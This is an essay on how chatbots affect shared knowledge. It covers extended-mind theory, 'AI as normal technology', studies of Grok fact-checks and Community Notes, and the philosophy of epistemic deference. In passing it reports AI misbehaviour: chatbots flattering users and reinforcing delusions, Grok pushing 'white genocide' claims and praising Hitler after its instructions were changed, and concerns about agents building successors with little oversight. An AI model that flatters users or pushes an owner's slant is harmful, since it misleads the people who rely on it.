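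A chatbot could still be part of its user's mind even though someone else controls it. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of someone's mind, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered names for him. He had no control over her memory, but he had good reason to trust her. A chatbot's user seldom knows who changed it or why. Clark and Chalmers also say that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a chatbot is part of its users' minds, updating it without telling them is a little like tampering with them, and the thesis supports restricting the owner.

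In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) endorse the idea of the extended mind and accept that earlier tools mostly reorganised mental work instead of weakening it. But like the Cosmos Institute, they think generative AI is different because it does the judging, or "epistemic labor", itself. They object only to delegation without rules, and want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on a variety of sources.

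### Knowledge that nobody holds

Otto once knew what his notebook contains, but modern societies also rely on knowledge that no single person has ever had. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a Crooked Timber blog post, describes markets, state bureaucracies and democracy as impersonal ways of processing knowledge too complex for any individual to grasp. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about prices. If frost kills part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, and a café owner in Oslo can respond sensibly by switching to a cheaper blend without ever hearing about the frost.

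In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group AI models with earlier tools and institutions. A language model summarises a huge amount of human writing, much as a price summarises a huge number of decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

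The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who both contributed to that paper, developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the term "coarse-graining" for a simplified picture that keeps the main features of something complicated and drops the rest. Macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough picture of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Small groups of people use gossip for similar purposes, and whole nations need prices, censuses and opinion surveys.

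If this is right, the takeover argument rests on the premise that people have a control over events that they in fact gave up long ago. For example, nobody controls the price of coffee. People have often described markets and states as creatures with minds of their own, as they now describe AI. Farrell and Shalizi think the "Singularity" that AI enthusiasts await, when technology transforms the human condition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

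They don't find this history comforting, because every simplification loses something, and the loss usually hurts some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders used a few broad grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the whole lot just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. In Maoist China, the state lost track of how much grain had been harvested, without computers playing any part. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

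AI models also have blind spots. Developers train them to do well on average, which makes them do worse in rare cases, and a model's output may not show that a case is rare. An official who comes across a strange case can use it to rethink the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the categories it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that software for analysing public comments finds broad patterns well but tends to miss the rare comment that would teach officials something new. In Flint, the important information first came as complaints that officials had not expected and did not want.

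Farrell and Shalizi also deny that AI could replace officials altogether. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s and 1940s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. These goals have no common unit, so a machine would have no single quantity to maximise, and the choice is political. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of goals. It is a weaker reason to rely on human judgement about facts, because a question such as how much lead is in the water has a right answer.

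### Electricity and cranes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of machines in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but to change society gradually and in familiar ways. Narayanan made the case again in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026.

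Narayanan mainly compares AI with electricity. Factory owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam engines had been, which did not work well. It took 40 years to discover that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new training for workers and new labour laws. Narayanan expects AI models and products to improve quickly, but he expects reorganising work around them to take decades. He thinks this reorganisation has not really started.

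Unreliability is one cause of delay. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, each complete 70 tasks out of 100. One always succeeds at the same 70, so its user can give it those and do the rest by hand. The other might fail at any task, so its user has to check all 100. None of the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply. The same difference matters when people ask AI about facts, because a source with known gaps is much easier to use than one with errors scattered at random.

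Narayanan compares people who work with AI to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He says this framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would automatically produce superintelligence or transform the economy. An AI might build its successor just by testing many small adjustments. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

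Part of Narayanan's argument quickly became outdated. He said in July that AI seemed far from the great creative leaps of human science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields, but within months AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His broader claim, that AI does best where someone can verify the result, has held up better, because people and computers can check a proof.

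He also describes a race between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, which he believes people can win because every better AI is also a better tool for them. The history of chess casts doubt on this. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could outplay the computer alone. Then the programs improved until the person had little or nothing to add. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which many disputes about public facts lack, so the same may not happen to human judgement in those disputes. But people lost their role in chess teams without anyone deciding that they should.

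Elsewhere, Narayanan raises concerns much like those of the people he is answering. He thinks AI running companies and hiring and firing people would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if it did what its makers intended. He opposes automating peer review because that would give AI control over the direction of research. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for the things they are worst at and so lose what little skill they had. On his account, AI remains a normal technology partly because people work to keep it that way.

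### The abacus and the calculator

In an essay for Nautilus, the mathematical biologist David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, offers a way to tell which tools lead to such a spiral. He separates "complementary" tools from "competitive" ones. The abacus is complementary, because expert users learn to calculate without it by picturing it in their heads. Mechanical calculators and GPS devices are competitive, because using them builds no such skill. People do better while they have the device, but without it they do no better than before, and sometimes worse.

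The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* groups Arabic numerals with the abacus as tools that people learn to use in their heads. Arabic numerals were the example behind Whitehead's famous remark, so this grouping weakens the use of that remark to defend chatbots.

However, the same tool can be complementary in one way and competitive in another. Thamus's complaint was in effect that writing competes with memory, but writing also taught people to follow long arguments. The effect of a chatbot depends heavily on how people use it. A pupil who asks why 12 goes into 52 four times may learn to divide, but one who copies down the answer, 144, will not. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Krakauer fears that apps and recommendation systems will sap people's ability to "explore options and exercise judgement". He thinks the question of how humans will come to terms with their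 "hybrid nature" is deeper than the question of how they will prevent a superintelligence from harming them. Clark could agree with much of that, though he is less inclined to see the tools as rivals.

### Who supplies the judgements

Markets and bureaucracies raise a different difficulty for the continuity view, because they depend on human judgement even though no one controls them. The price of coffee reflects the frost because growers and traders worked out what it would do to the harvest. Farrell and colleagues accept this. They write that social technologies work only because people can perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them, and set new goals. In 2025 they thought all AI systems were still very far from these abilities, and they treated AI that acted more like an intelligent agent as a separate, hypothetical case.

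That case is less hypothetical than it was. People still set most of the goals, but a coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. In a modest way, it acts on the world and learns from the result. What it learns is more than a summary of what people have written, because nobody had written down what would happen when that program ran.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) concludes that widely used language models are becoming social actors. It takes the term from the sociologist Talcott Parsons and applies it to anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others in a social system. This definition is so broad that it might include a guard dog, so calling the models social actors proves little. The paper's stronger point is that there is a feedback loop, in which people act on the models' answers and records of their actions become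 training data for later models.

To extend their case to agents, defenders of continuity would have to show that human judgement still enters these institutions at the points that matter. If agents forecast the coffee harvest, traded the coffee and wrote the market reports, the price would look the same but would summarise the agents' conclusions. This might work well, since a satellite can detect frost too. But the long history of markets would be a poor guide to such a market, because all earlier markets relied on human judgement.

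They would also have to show that the people in charge of agents can recognise bad work and stop it. A crane operator can see the load, but a manager who reads only the agent's own summary of a 200-page report has the authority to reject it without knowing whether it is sound. How often this happens varies by workplace, and Farrell and Shalizi are right that researchers should study it. The comparison is weakest in AI research, where agents help to build their successors and fewer people may be watching.

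## The view that chatbots can restore agreement about facts

Other writers agree with Harari that chatbots are unlike earlier media but think this is mostly good. In their view, people have already stopped agreeing on many facts, and chatbots could restore some of that agreement. The philosopher Dan Williams of the University of Sussex argued this in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. His essay builds on *Pro-social media*, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews gives chatbots "one cheer".

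### Social media in reverse

After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, the investor Paul Graham commented on X, and many people on the right attacked him. Some users in the thread asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI has built into X, whether Good had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, which many of Graham's critics did not want to hear. Matthews writes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give similar answers.

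Matthews distinguishes "diverging" from "converging" media. The printing press was diverging, because readers could compare texts that no medieval monk had seen side by side, and notice contradictions. Social media is diverging too, because each user gets a feed chosen to hold their attention. American television news was converging, because there were only three networks, and in the mid-1960s 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of their newscasts. Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the networks, because companies train them on much the same text and they answer everybody in much the same way until a user supplies some context.

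Williams also claims that opinion will converge on the views of experts. In Williams's account, social media moved influence from experts to the public, but chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to summaries of the essay on the news site Hvylya, Williams also thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts because they are polite and can take someone through complicated evidence while responding to that person's doubts. For example, a parent worried about a vaccine can ask a chatbot about the one study a friend mentioned, and then ask follow-up questions, which a leaflet cannot answer.

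The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will weaken experts' authority rather than strengthen it. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 and answered doubts by pointing out that he was a doctor and a scientist. Page's view is compatible with the prediction that experts will gain, because chatbots could spread what most experts agree on while making it harder for any one expert to demand belief. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical that chatbots can restore agreement. It predicts that most people will go on following little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

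Matthews's own warning comes from the television era, when Americans shared a slanted picture of the world. The networks relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and official spokesmen. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air, because the mood of the country had changed.

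The same could happen with chatbots. A chatbot asked in the spring of 2015 whether Flint's water was safe would probably have given the official view, since most authoritative sources were repeating it. Williams accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that a loss of diversity could be dangerous. He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of chatbots.

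### Why companies might want accurate answers

Social media companies make money by holding people's attention, and outrage does that well. Williams thinks AI companies have a better incentive. Hvylya quotes him as saying they compete to build "the most intelligent, impressive, and useful systems possible" for vast numbers of varied users, including businesses that need reliable facts. A law firm will look for another chatbot if the one it uses invents court cases. The accuracy that the firm pays for also benefits the public if the same model answers their questions about vaccines.

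This incentive is weaker when customers can't tell that an answer is wrong. The law firm learns about the invented case when a judge asks to see it, but few people find out that a chatbot gave them a slanted account of a war.

Advertising could weaken it further. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* says that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have put advertisements in their chatbots or AI search, and that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. A company that sells advertising has a reason to keep people talking, as social media companies do. Williams said in a later conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, that anyone predicting AI's effect on public information has to think about the companies' business models.

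Matthews worries most about flattery. A chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear would push people apart, and in extreme cases it can support delusions. He suspects this affects a minority of users after long conversations, and that the threat of large damages is making companies correct it, but he isn't sure.

So far, competition has not made all chatbots accurate. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a test of six models on voting information for the American midterm elections. The best, GPT-5.5, gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time. The worst, Muse Spark, did so 61% of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Across all six models, 12% of the answers could have misled people in ways that affected their ability to vote.

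### A million and a half questions to Grok

The best evidence about how people use chatbots to settle disputes comes from X, where they ask in public. Someone who doubts a post replies "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot Grok usually posts an answer within about a minute. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, has offered a similar service there.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements.

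That is less convergence than Matthews's theory suggests. But people tend to ask about claims that are already in dispute, and professional fact-checkers often disagree about those too. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's rating matched a human fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X and did not differ significantly from the humans.

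The researchers later revised the paper, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives the new figures. The count of requests is now 1,555,275. On a larger sample of 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On this evidence, Grok agrees with a professional about as often as another professional does. That is a modest standard, since two professionals disagree about four times in ten.

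Wack and Warren also compared the bots on 600 requests from early 2026 and found more agreement. Excluding claims it could not resolve, Perplexity accepted 84.2% of the claims that Grok had rated true and rejected 79.8% of those that Grok had rated false. Much of the earlier disagreement may therefore have concerned claims that were partly true. Still, for about one in five of the claims that Grok had rated either true or false, users would have received a different answer depending on which bot they asked.

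Chatbots have the most trouble with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts about the war, which was changing by the hour. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Some of the models wrongly identified AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official.

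The timing of Full Fact's test matters because once a fact-checker has published an article, a chatbot can find it and repeat its conclusion. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models did poorly alone and much better with well-chosen evidence, which supports this explanation. A chatbot may therefore seem able to replace fact-checkers even though it depends on their work.

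### Trust that depends on party

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which both bots were more likely to rate inaccurate. Earlier studies with human fact-checkers and crowds had found the same pattern.

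The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants learned that the fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split by party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. The reputation of a chatbot's owner can evidently affect whether people accept a correction, even when the correction is sound.

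Partisans do not always resist correction, though. In an experiment that LSE USAPP (2025) describes, fact-checks worked on Republicans, and AI fact-checks worked especially well. A chatbot may benefit at first from seeming nonpartisan, but may lose that advantage once people associate it with one side.

### Notes that need people who disagree

Before Grok arrived, X had another way to correct posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

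To see how this differs from a majority vote, take a simplified case in which raters belong to two camps, blue and red. For each note, X estimates q, the note's appeal across both camps, and d, how strongly it divides them. The share of blue raters who find the note helpful is then q + d, and the share of red raters is q − d.

- Ninety blue raters and ten red raters look at note A. All the blue raters find it helpful and none of the red ones do. A simple count gives 90% approval. But q + d = 1 and q − d = 0, so q is only 0.5.
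- Fifty blue and fifty red raters look at note B, and 35 in each camp find it helpful. A simple count gives just 70%. Here q + d and q − d both equal 0.7, so q is 0.7 and d is zero.

If X required a q of 0.6, it would show note B but not note A. The real system estimates the camps from people's past ratings instead of asking about their politics, and it adjusts for raters who like almost everything. Neither camp can get a note shown by outnumbering the other, but the system can still approve a false note if both camps share the mistake.

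Wack and Warren compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The model | Raters who usually disagree |
| Posts that received a public answer | At least 83% | 3.3% |
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

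The comparison favours Grok because the sample included only posts that someone had asked Grok about. Still, the notes are rare and slow to appear. Volunteers had written at least one for 15.6% of the posts, but most of those notes never got enough support to be shown.

X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and readers saw none of them. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those it rated either true or false. People seem to doubt true claims about as often as false ones, and a chatbot can reassure them that a claim is true, which Community Notes can't do.

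### An AI that proposes and an AI that decides

Volunteers became less active after Grok arrived. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok arrived to estimate what would have happened without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that estimate. Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it. Three months is a short baseline, and something else may have changed at the same time.

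Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, think the systems complement each other. They studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that few of the posts people asked about also received notes. Grok's answers usually reached few people, and 76.8% of users used it only once. Even so, people might stop volunteering if they feel that a machine is already doing the job.

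X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025. Researchers ran one such system there for three months, according to an abstract that Human Progress reproduces. The system searched the web and X, examined images and video, and then drafted notes. Indicator found that AI writers produced 11% of the notes that human raters judged helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January. The increase does not prove that the notes improved, because the AI writers may have submitted more of them.

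The same language model could write a note or a reply from Grok, but only the note needs approval from raters with different politics before others see it. If the model misreads a video, the raters have a chance to stop the note, but readers have to catch the mistake in Grok's reply after it appears.

Human approval takes time and leaves most posts without a note. It also protects people only if raters make up their own minds. If raters from both camps ask the same chatbot whether a note is right, they will tend to agree with its answer and therefore with each other. X's formula would then count one chatbot's answer many times and treat it as agreement across a political divide.

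### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Good experimental evidence supports the hope that patient explanation can change minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, then answered their reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts would do little to change them.

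Bobek and colleagues cite later work with similar results. Boissin and colleagues (2025) again found substantial reductions, and Chae and Tewksbury (2026) found that people could be persuaded even when they knew AI had written the text.

Suspicion of bias can weaken the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, also over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT corrected fewer misconceptions when people had first read that it was biased against their party. Politicians who dislike a chatbot's answers could reduce its influence by calling it partisan, even if it isn't.

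These conversations also tested the chatbot under favourable conditions, because the researchers chose beliefs that the evidence contradicts and told the chatbot what to argue for. Outside an experiment, someone who holds such a belief might never ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot might be wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that fact-checks from an earlier model could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood could also use a chatbot to persuade people with tailored arguments.

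### When the owner changes the answers

*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the hidden instructions that xAI gave Grok 4. They allow Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Most users would welcome that instruction, but xAI could just as easily have replaced it with a very different one.

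In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about chatbots, takes the episode as a warning that people who trust chatbots as they trust Wikipedia are at the mercy of a few powerful owners.

That July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", as The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* recounts. xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

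The Argument finds some comfort in this failure. Models learn from books, newspapers and scientific journals, so it is difficult to turn them against mainstream views without making them useless. In one analysis, Grok 4 still leaned left, slightly more than Claude did. *The New York Times* found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had Grok and three other models assess articles from Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia that Grok writes for xAI, and found that Grok rated its own work as biased.

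But the change *The New York Times* measured suggests that an owner can sometimes succeed. The best-known cases are those with absurd results, and a small, consistent slant would attract much less attention. The Argument itself says that after models have learned from all that text, companies train them to follow mainstream expert opinion. The agreement Williams hopes for therefore depends partly on company policy, which a new owner or a hostile government could try to reverse.

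In an October 2026 study, the research and design studio Convovo used developer interfaces to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend a single candidate in each of nearly 500 American elections. Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. They named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when asked directly.

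The study also showed how a chatbot's choice of sources can change its answer, although choosing a candidate is not a question of fact. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, while ChatGPT often relied on Wikipedia and the Associated Press. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* describes a follow-up on 30 of the races with web search switched off. Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, while GPT still picked Democrats in 24. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to have come largely from what it searched for and found. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers couldn't read or remove. They couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the result.

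### Agreeing and hearing the same answer

Even if chatbots bring most people back to the same facts, those people may believe a claim only because the same system told them it was true. They would then have received the same answer without sharing a judgement, which requires weighing the reasons for the claim, answering one another's objections and reaching the same conclusion.

Accepting an answer without checking the evidence is often reasonable. Newspaper readers who accept a jury's verdict have not heard the evidence, but twelve people have, and the defendant can appeal. A chatbot's answer to a settled question has similar support, because many researchers have already debated it. In the terms of Farrell and Shalizi's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the chatbot connects readers with those researchers, though usually without naming them. But a chatbot may be the first to judge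 a video posted an hour ago, so the case for relying on chatbots is stronger for vaccines than for breaking news.

Private answers also do little to create common knowledge. They are like the sealed letters that told Denise and Carl about the lead in their water. A million people could get the same answer from a chatbot and still each believe that their neighbours think otherwise. To rely on one another's agreement, they would also need to know that the others had asked and believed the answer. Grok's public replies could help, but most reach few people.

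People also need reasons if they are to do more than repeat a verdict. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot gave evidence in response to each person's argument, so participants could weigh it and later explain why they had changed their minds. Grok's replies on X usually offer less evidence. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

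A shared judgement also has to be open to correction by people who disagree with it. Volunteers who rate a note help decide what everyone will see, but someone who gets a chatbot to correct its answer may change only that conversation. If Flint had relied on chatbots in 2015, LeeAnne Walters might have got hers to agree that her tap water had high levels of lead, while her neighbours' chatbots kept telling them the water was safe.

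## When it is reasonable to let a machine decide what to believe

LeeAnne Walters's neighbours in Flint had to take somebody's word about the lead in their water. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means believing something because a source that seems better placed to know says so. The neighbours could defer and still have epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons, because they could assess their reasons for trusting one source over another. If autonomy required relying on nobody, they could have had it only by forming no opinion about the lead. Philosophers disagree about how much of this assessment a reasonable person can hand over to others, and they have recently begun to ask how much can be handed over to machines.

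### Kant's physician

In his famous 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant told readers to have the courage to use their own understanding, and said that so many people never do because of laziness and cowardice. A chatbot can now take the place of all three aids that Kant said were comfortable to have: "a book that thinks for me", a pastor who acts as one's conscience and a physician who prescribes one's diet.

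Kant asked for less than the slogan suggests. He blamed people for lacking courage rather than understanding, and he was thinking mainly of religion, where self-appointed guardians kept adults from judging doctrine for themselves. He also expected officers to carry out orders, citizens to pay taxes and pastors to teach what their church teaches, but he thought each must be free to criticise the orders, taxes or doctrine in print. Kant thought a whole public could reach enlightenment more easily than one person alone. His view is compatible with taking a doctor's advice, as long as others may argue in print that the doctor is wrong.

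### Ninety-nine physicists

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that "think for oneself" was a romantic ideal and, as a general rule, bad advice. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

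Suppose Ann has studied a question properly and Ben hasn't. Hardwig argues that if Ben has good reasons to think Ann did the work, he has good reasons to believe her result, even if he couldn't follow the work himself. Anyone who denies this has to accept the odd conclusion that people become less rational as their society discovers more, because each of them can check a smaller share of the discoveries.

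Hardwig also thinks it is sometimes irrational to make up one's own mind. A patient who reads a little about an illness and makes their own diagnosis has replaced a trained judgement with a crude one. Patients can put objections to the doctor, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether an objection is any good. Patients can also ask other doctors about the first one, which helps, but then they are relying on those doctors.

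Experts are in much the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then searched the results for 47 rare events. Many of the authors could not have said where a given number in the paper came from. None of them could have revised the theory it tested, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig therefore leaves readers to choose between two conclusions, that people can know things without having the evidence or that only the group knows them.

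Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure. He concedes that they have no good way to choose when the experts are divided. Flint's residents had grounds for suspicion early in 2015, and by September the experts were openly divided. Hardwig adds that a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

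### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski thinks that someone who has found a trustworthy authority should set aside their own opinion. On her "preemption" thesis, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against it, rather than adding to them. She adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had applied it to political authority. In her view, a person should treat a source this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, accepts that even a GPS device can be an authority in this sense. She sees no conflict with autonomy, because people judge for themselves whom to trust, and governing their own beliefs well will often lead them to defer.

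Zagzebski's main argument is the track-record argument. If a source is more reliable than I am, I can expect to do worse whenever I override it with my own opinion. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that people can also suspend belief when they disagree with an expert, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replied that experts can recommend suspending belief too, so following them still gives the better record.

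Zagzebski also argues from self-trust. People can't test their own faculties without using them, so they have to trust them, and consistency then requires them to trust others whose faculties are similar. Baril isn't convinced by this in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book. On Zagzebski's account, self-trust is rational because it brings inner harmony. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone has promised you a cupcake for doing so. The promise would give you no reason to trust someone else, however similar the two of you are. Whether or not Baril is right, the argument does little to support trust in AI, because AI doesn't work much like a person, so trust in a machine has to be based on its record.

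The rival "total evidence" view treats an expert's word as one reason among others, though perhaps a very weighty one. Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, compares the weighing to calculating a student's final grade. If Maria is 80% confident of a claim, you are 90% confident on the same evidence, and her opinion deserves twice the weight of yours, your new confidence should be (80 + 80 + 90) ÷ 3, or about 83%.

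Dougherty thinks people should disregard their own reasoning only if they are certain they have no idea what they are doing. More often, an expert is so far ahead that thinking the matter through would be a waste of time. He suspects this common experience makes preemption attractive. But saving time is a practical reason not to start thinking, and doesn't show that people should ignore conclusions they have already reached.

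### Seventy and ninety

Arithmetic settles part of this dispute. Suppose a person and an AI both judge whether each of 100 houses has lead pipes. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 houses | 7 houses |
| Person wrong | 27 houses | 3 houses |

They agree about 66 houses and are right about 63 of them (95%). They disagree about the other 34, and the AI is right about 27 of those (79%).

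Zagzebski's track-record argument is strong here. Someone who always follows the AI gets 90 houses right, while someone who follows their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

The person's opinion is still useful for deciding which of the AI's answers to check first. If the city can afford to dig at only 34 houses, it will find seven of the AI's mistakes by digging at the 34 disputed houses, compared with three or four by digging at random. The person can also settle disagreements between machines. Two AIs that are each right 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will disagree about 18 houses. Tossing a coin would get nine of those right, whereas siding with the person would get between 12 and 13 right and raise the total number of correct answers from 90 to nearly 94.

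All of this depends on the person forming a view before seeing the AI's answer. If they just copy the AI, the two will agree about all 100 houses and be right about 90, so their agreement won't help distinguish the ten mistakes from the 90 correct answers.

Jäger (2015) points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that preemption works especially badly when the person and the authority already agree, as the example shows. Someone who discards their own reasons will be 90% confident about every house, though they could be 95% confident about the two-thirds on which they and the AI agree. Dougherty's averaging has the same weakness. If the AI is 90% confident and the person 70%, giving the AI double weight produces 83%, which is lower than the AI's confidence alone. Averaging makes sense when two people judge the same evidence, as Maria and her friend do, but agreement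 based on separate evidence should make both more confident than either was before.

Disagreeing with the AI is not enough reason to overrule it, since it is right in nearly four out of five disagreements. The benefit of agreement disappears if the person and the AI tend to get the same houses wrong. Suppose the person is also wrong about eight of the ten houses that the AI gets wrong. They will then agree about 76 houses and be right about 68 of them, or 89%, which is no better than the AI alone.

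In real life, people seldom know figures like 70% and 90%, which vary with the subject and can change whenever the owner replaces the model. For some questions, no such figures exist. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) finds that people increasingly treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right for them. No later event will clearly show whether the answer was correct, so a model can't build a track record on these questions, and the track-record argument doesn't apply to them.

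### When a machine counts as an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the philosophers' dispute to AI. Lange borrows Jäger's definition of an authority as one that is much better placed than the user on a particular subject, is able and prepared to help, and is correctly recognised by the user as such. Some philosophers would exclude AI because they think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange argues that some AI systems already seem to do an authority's job, which counts against requiring beliefs.

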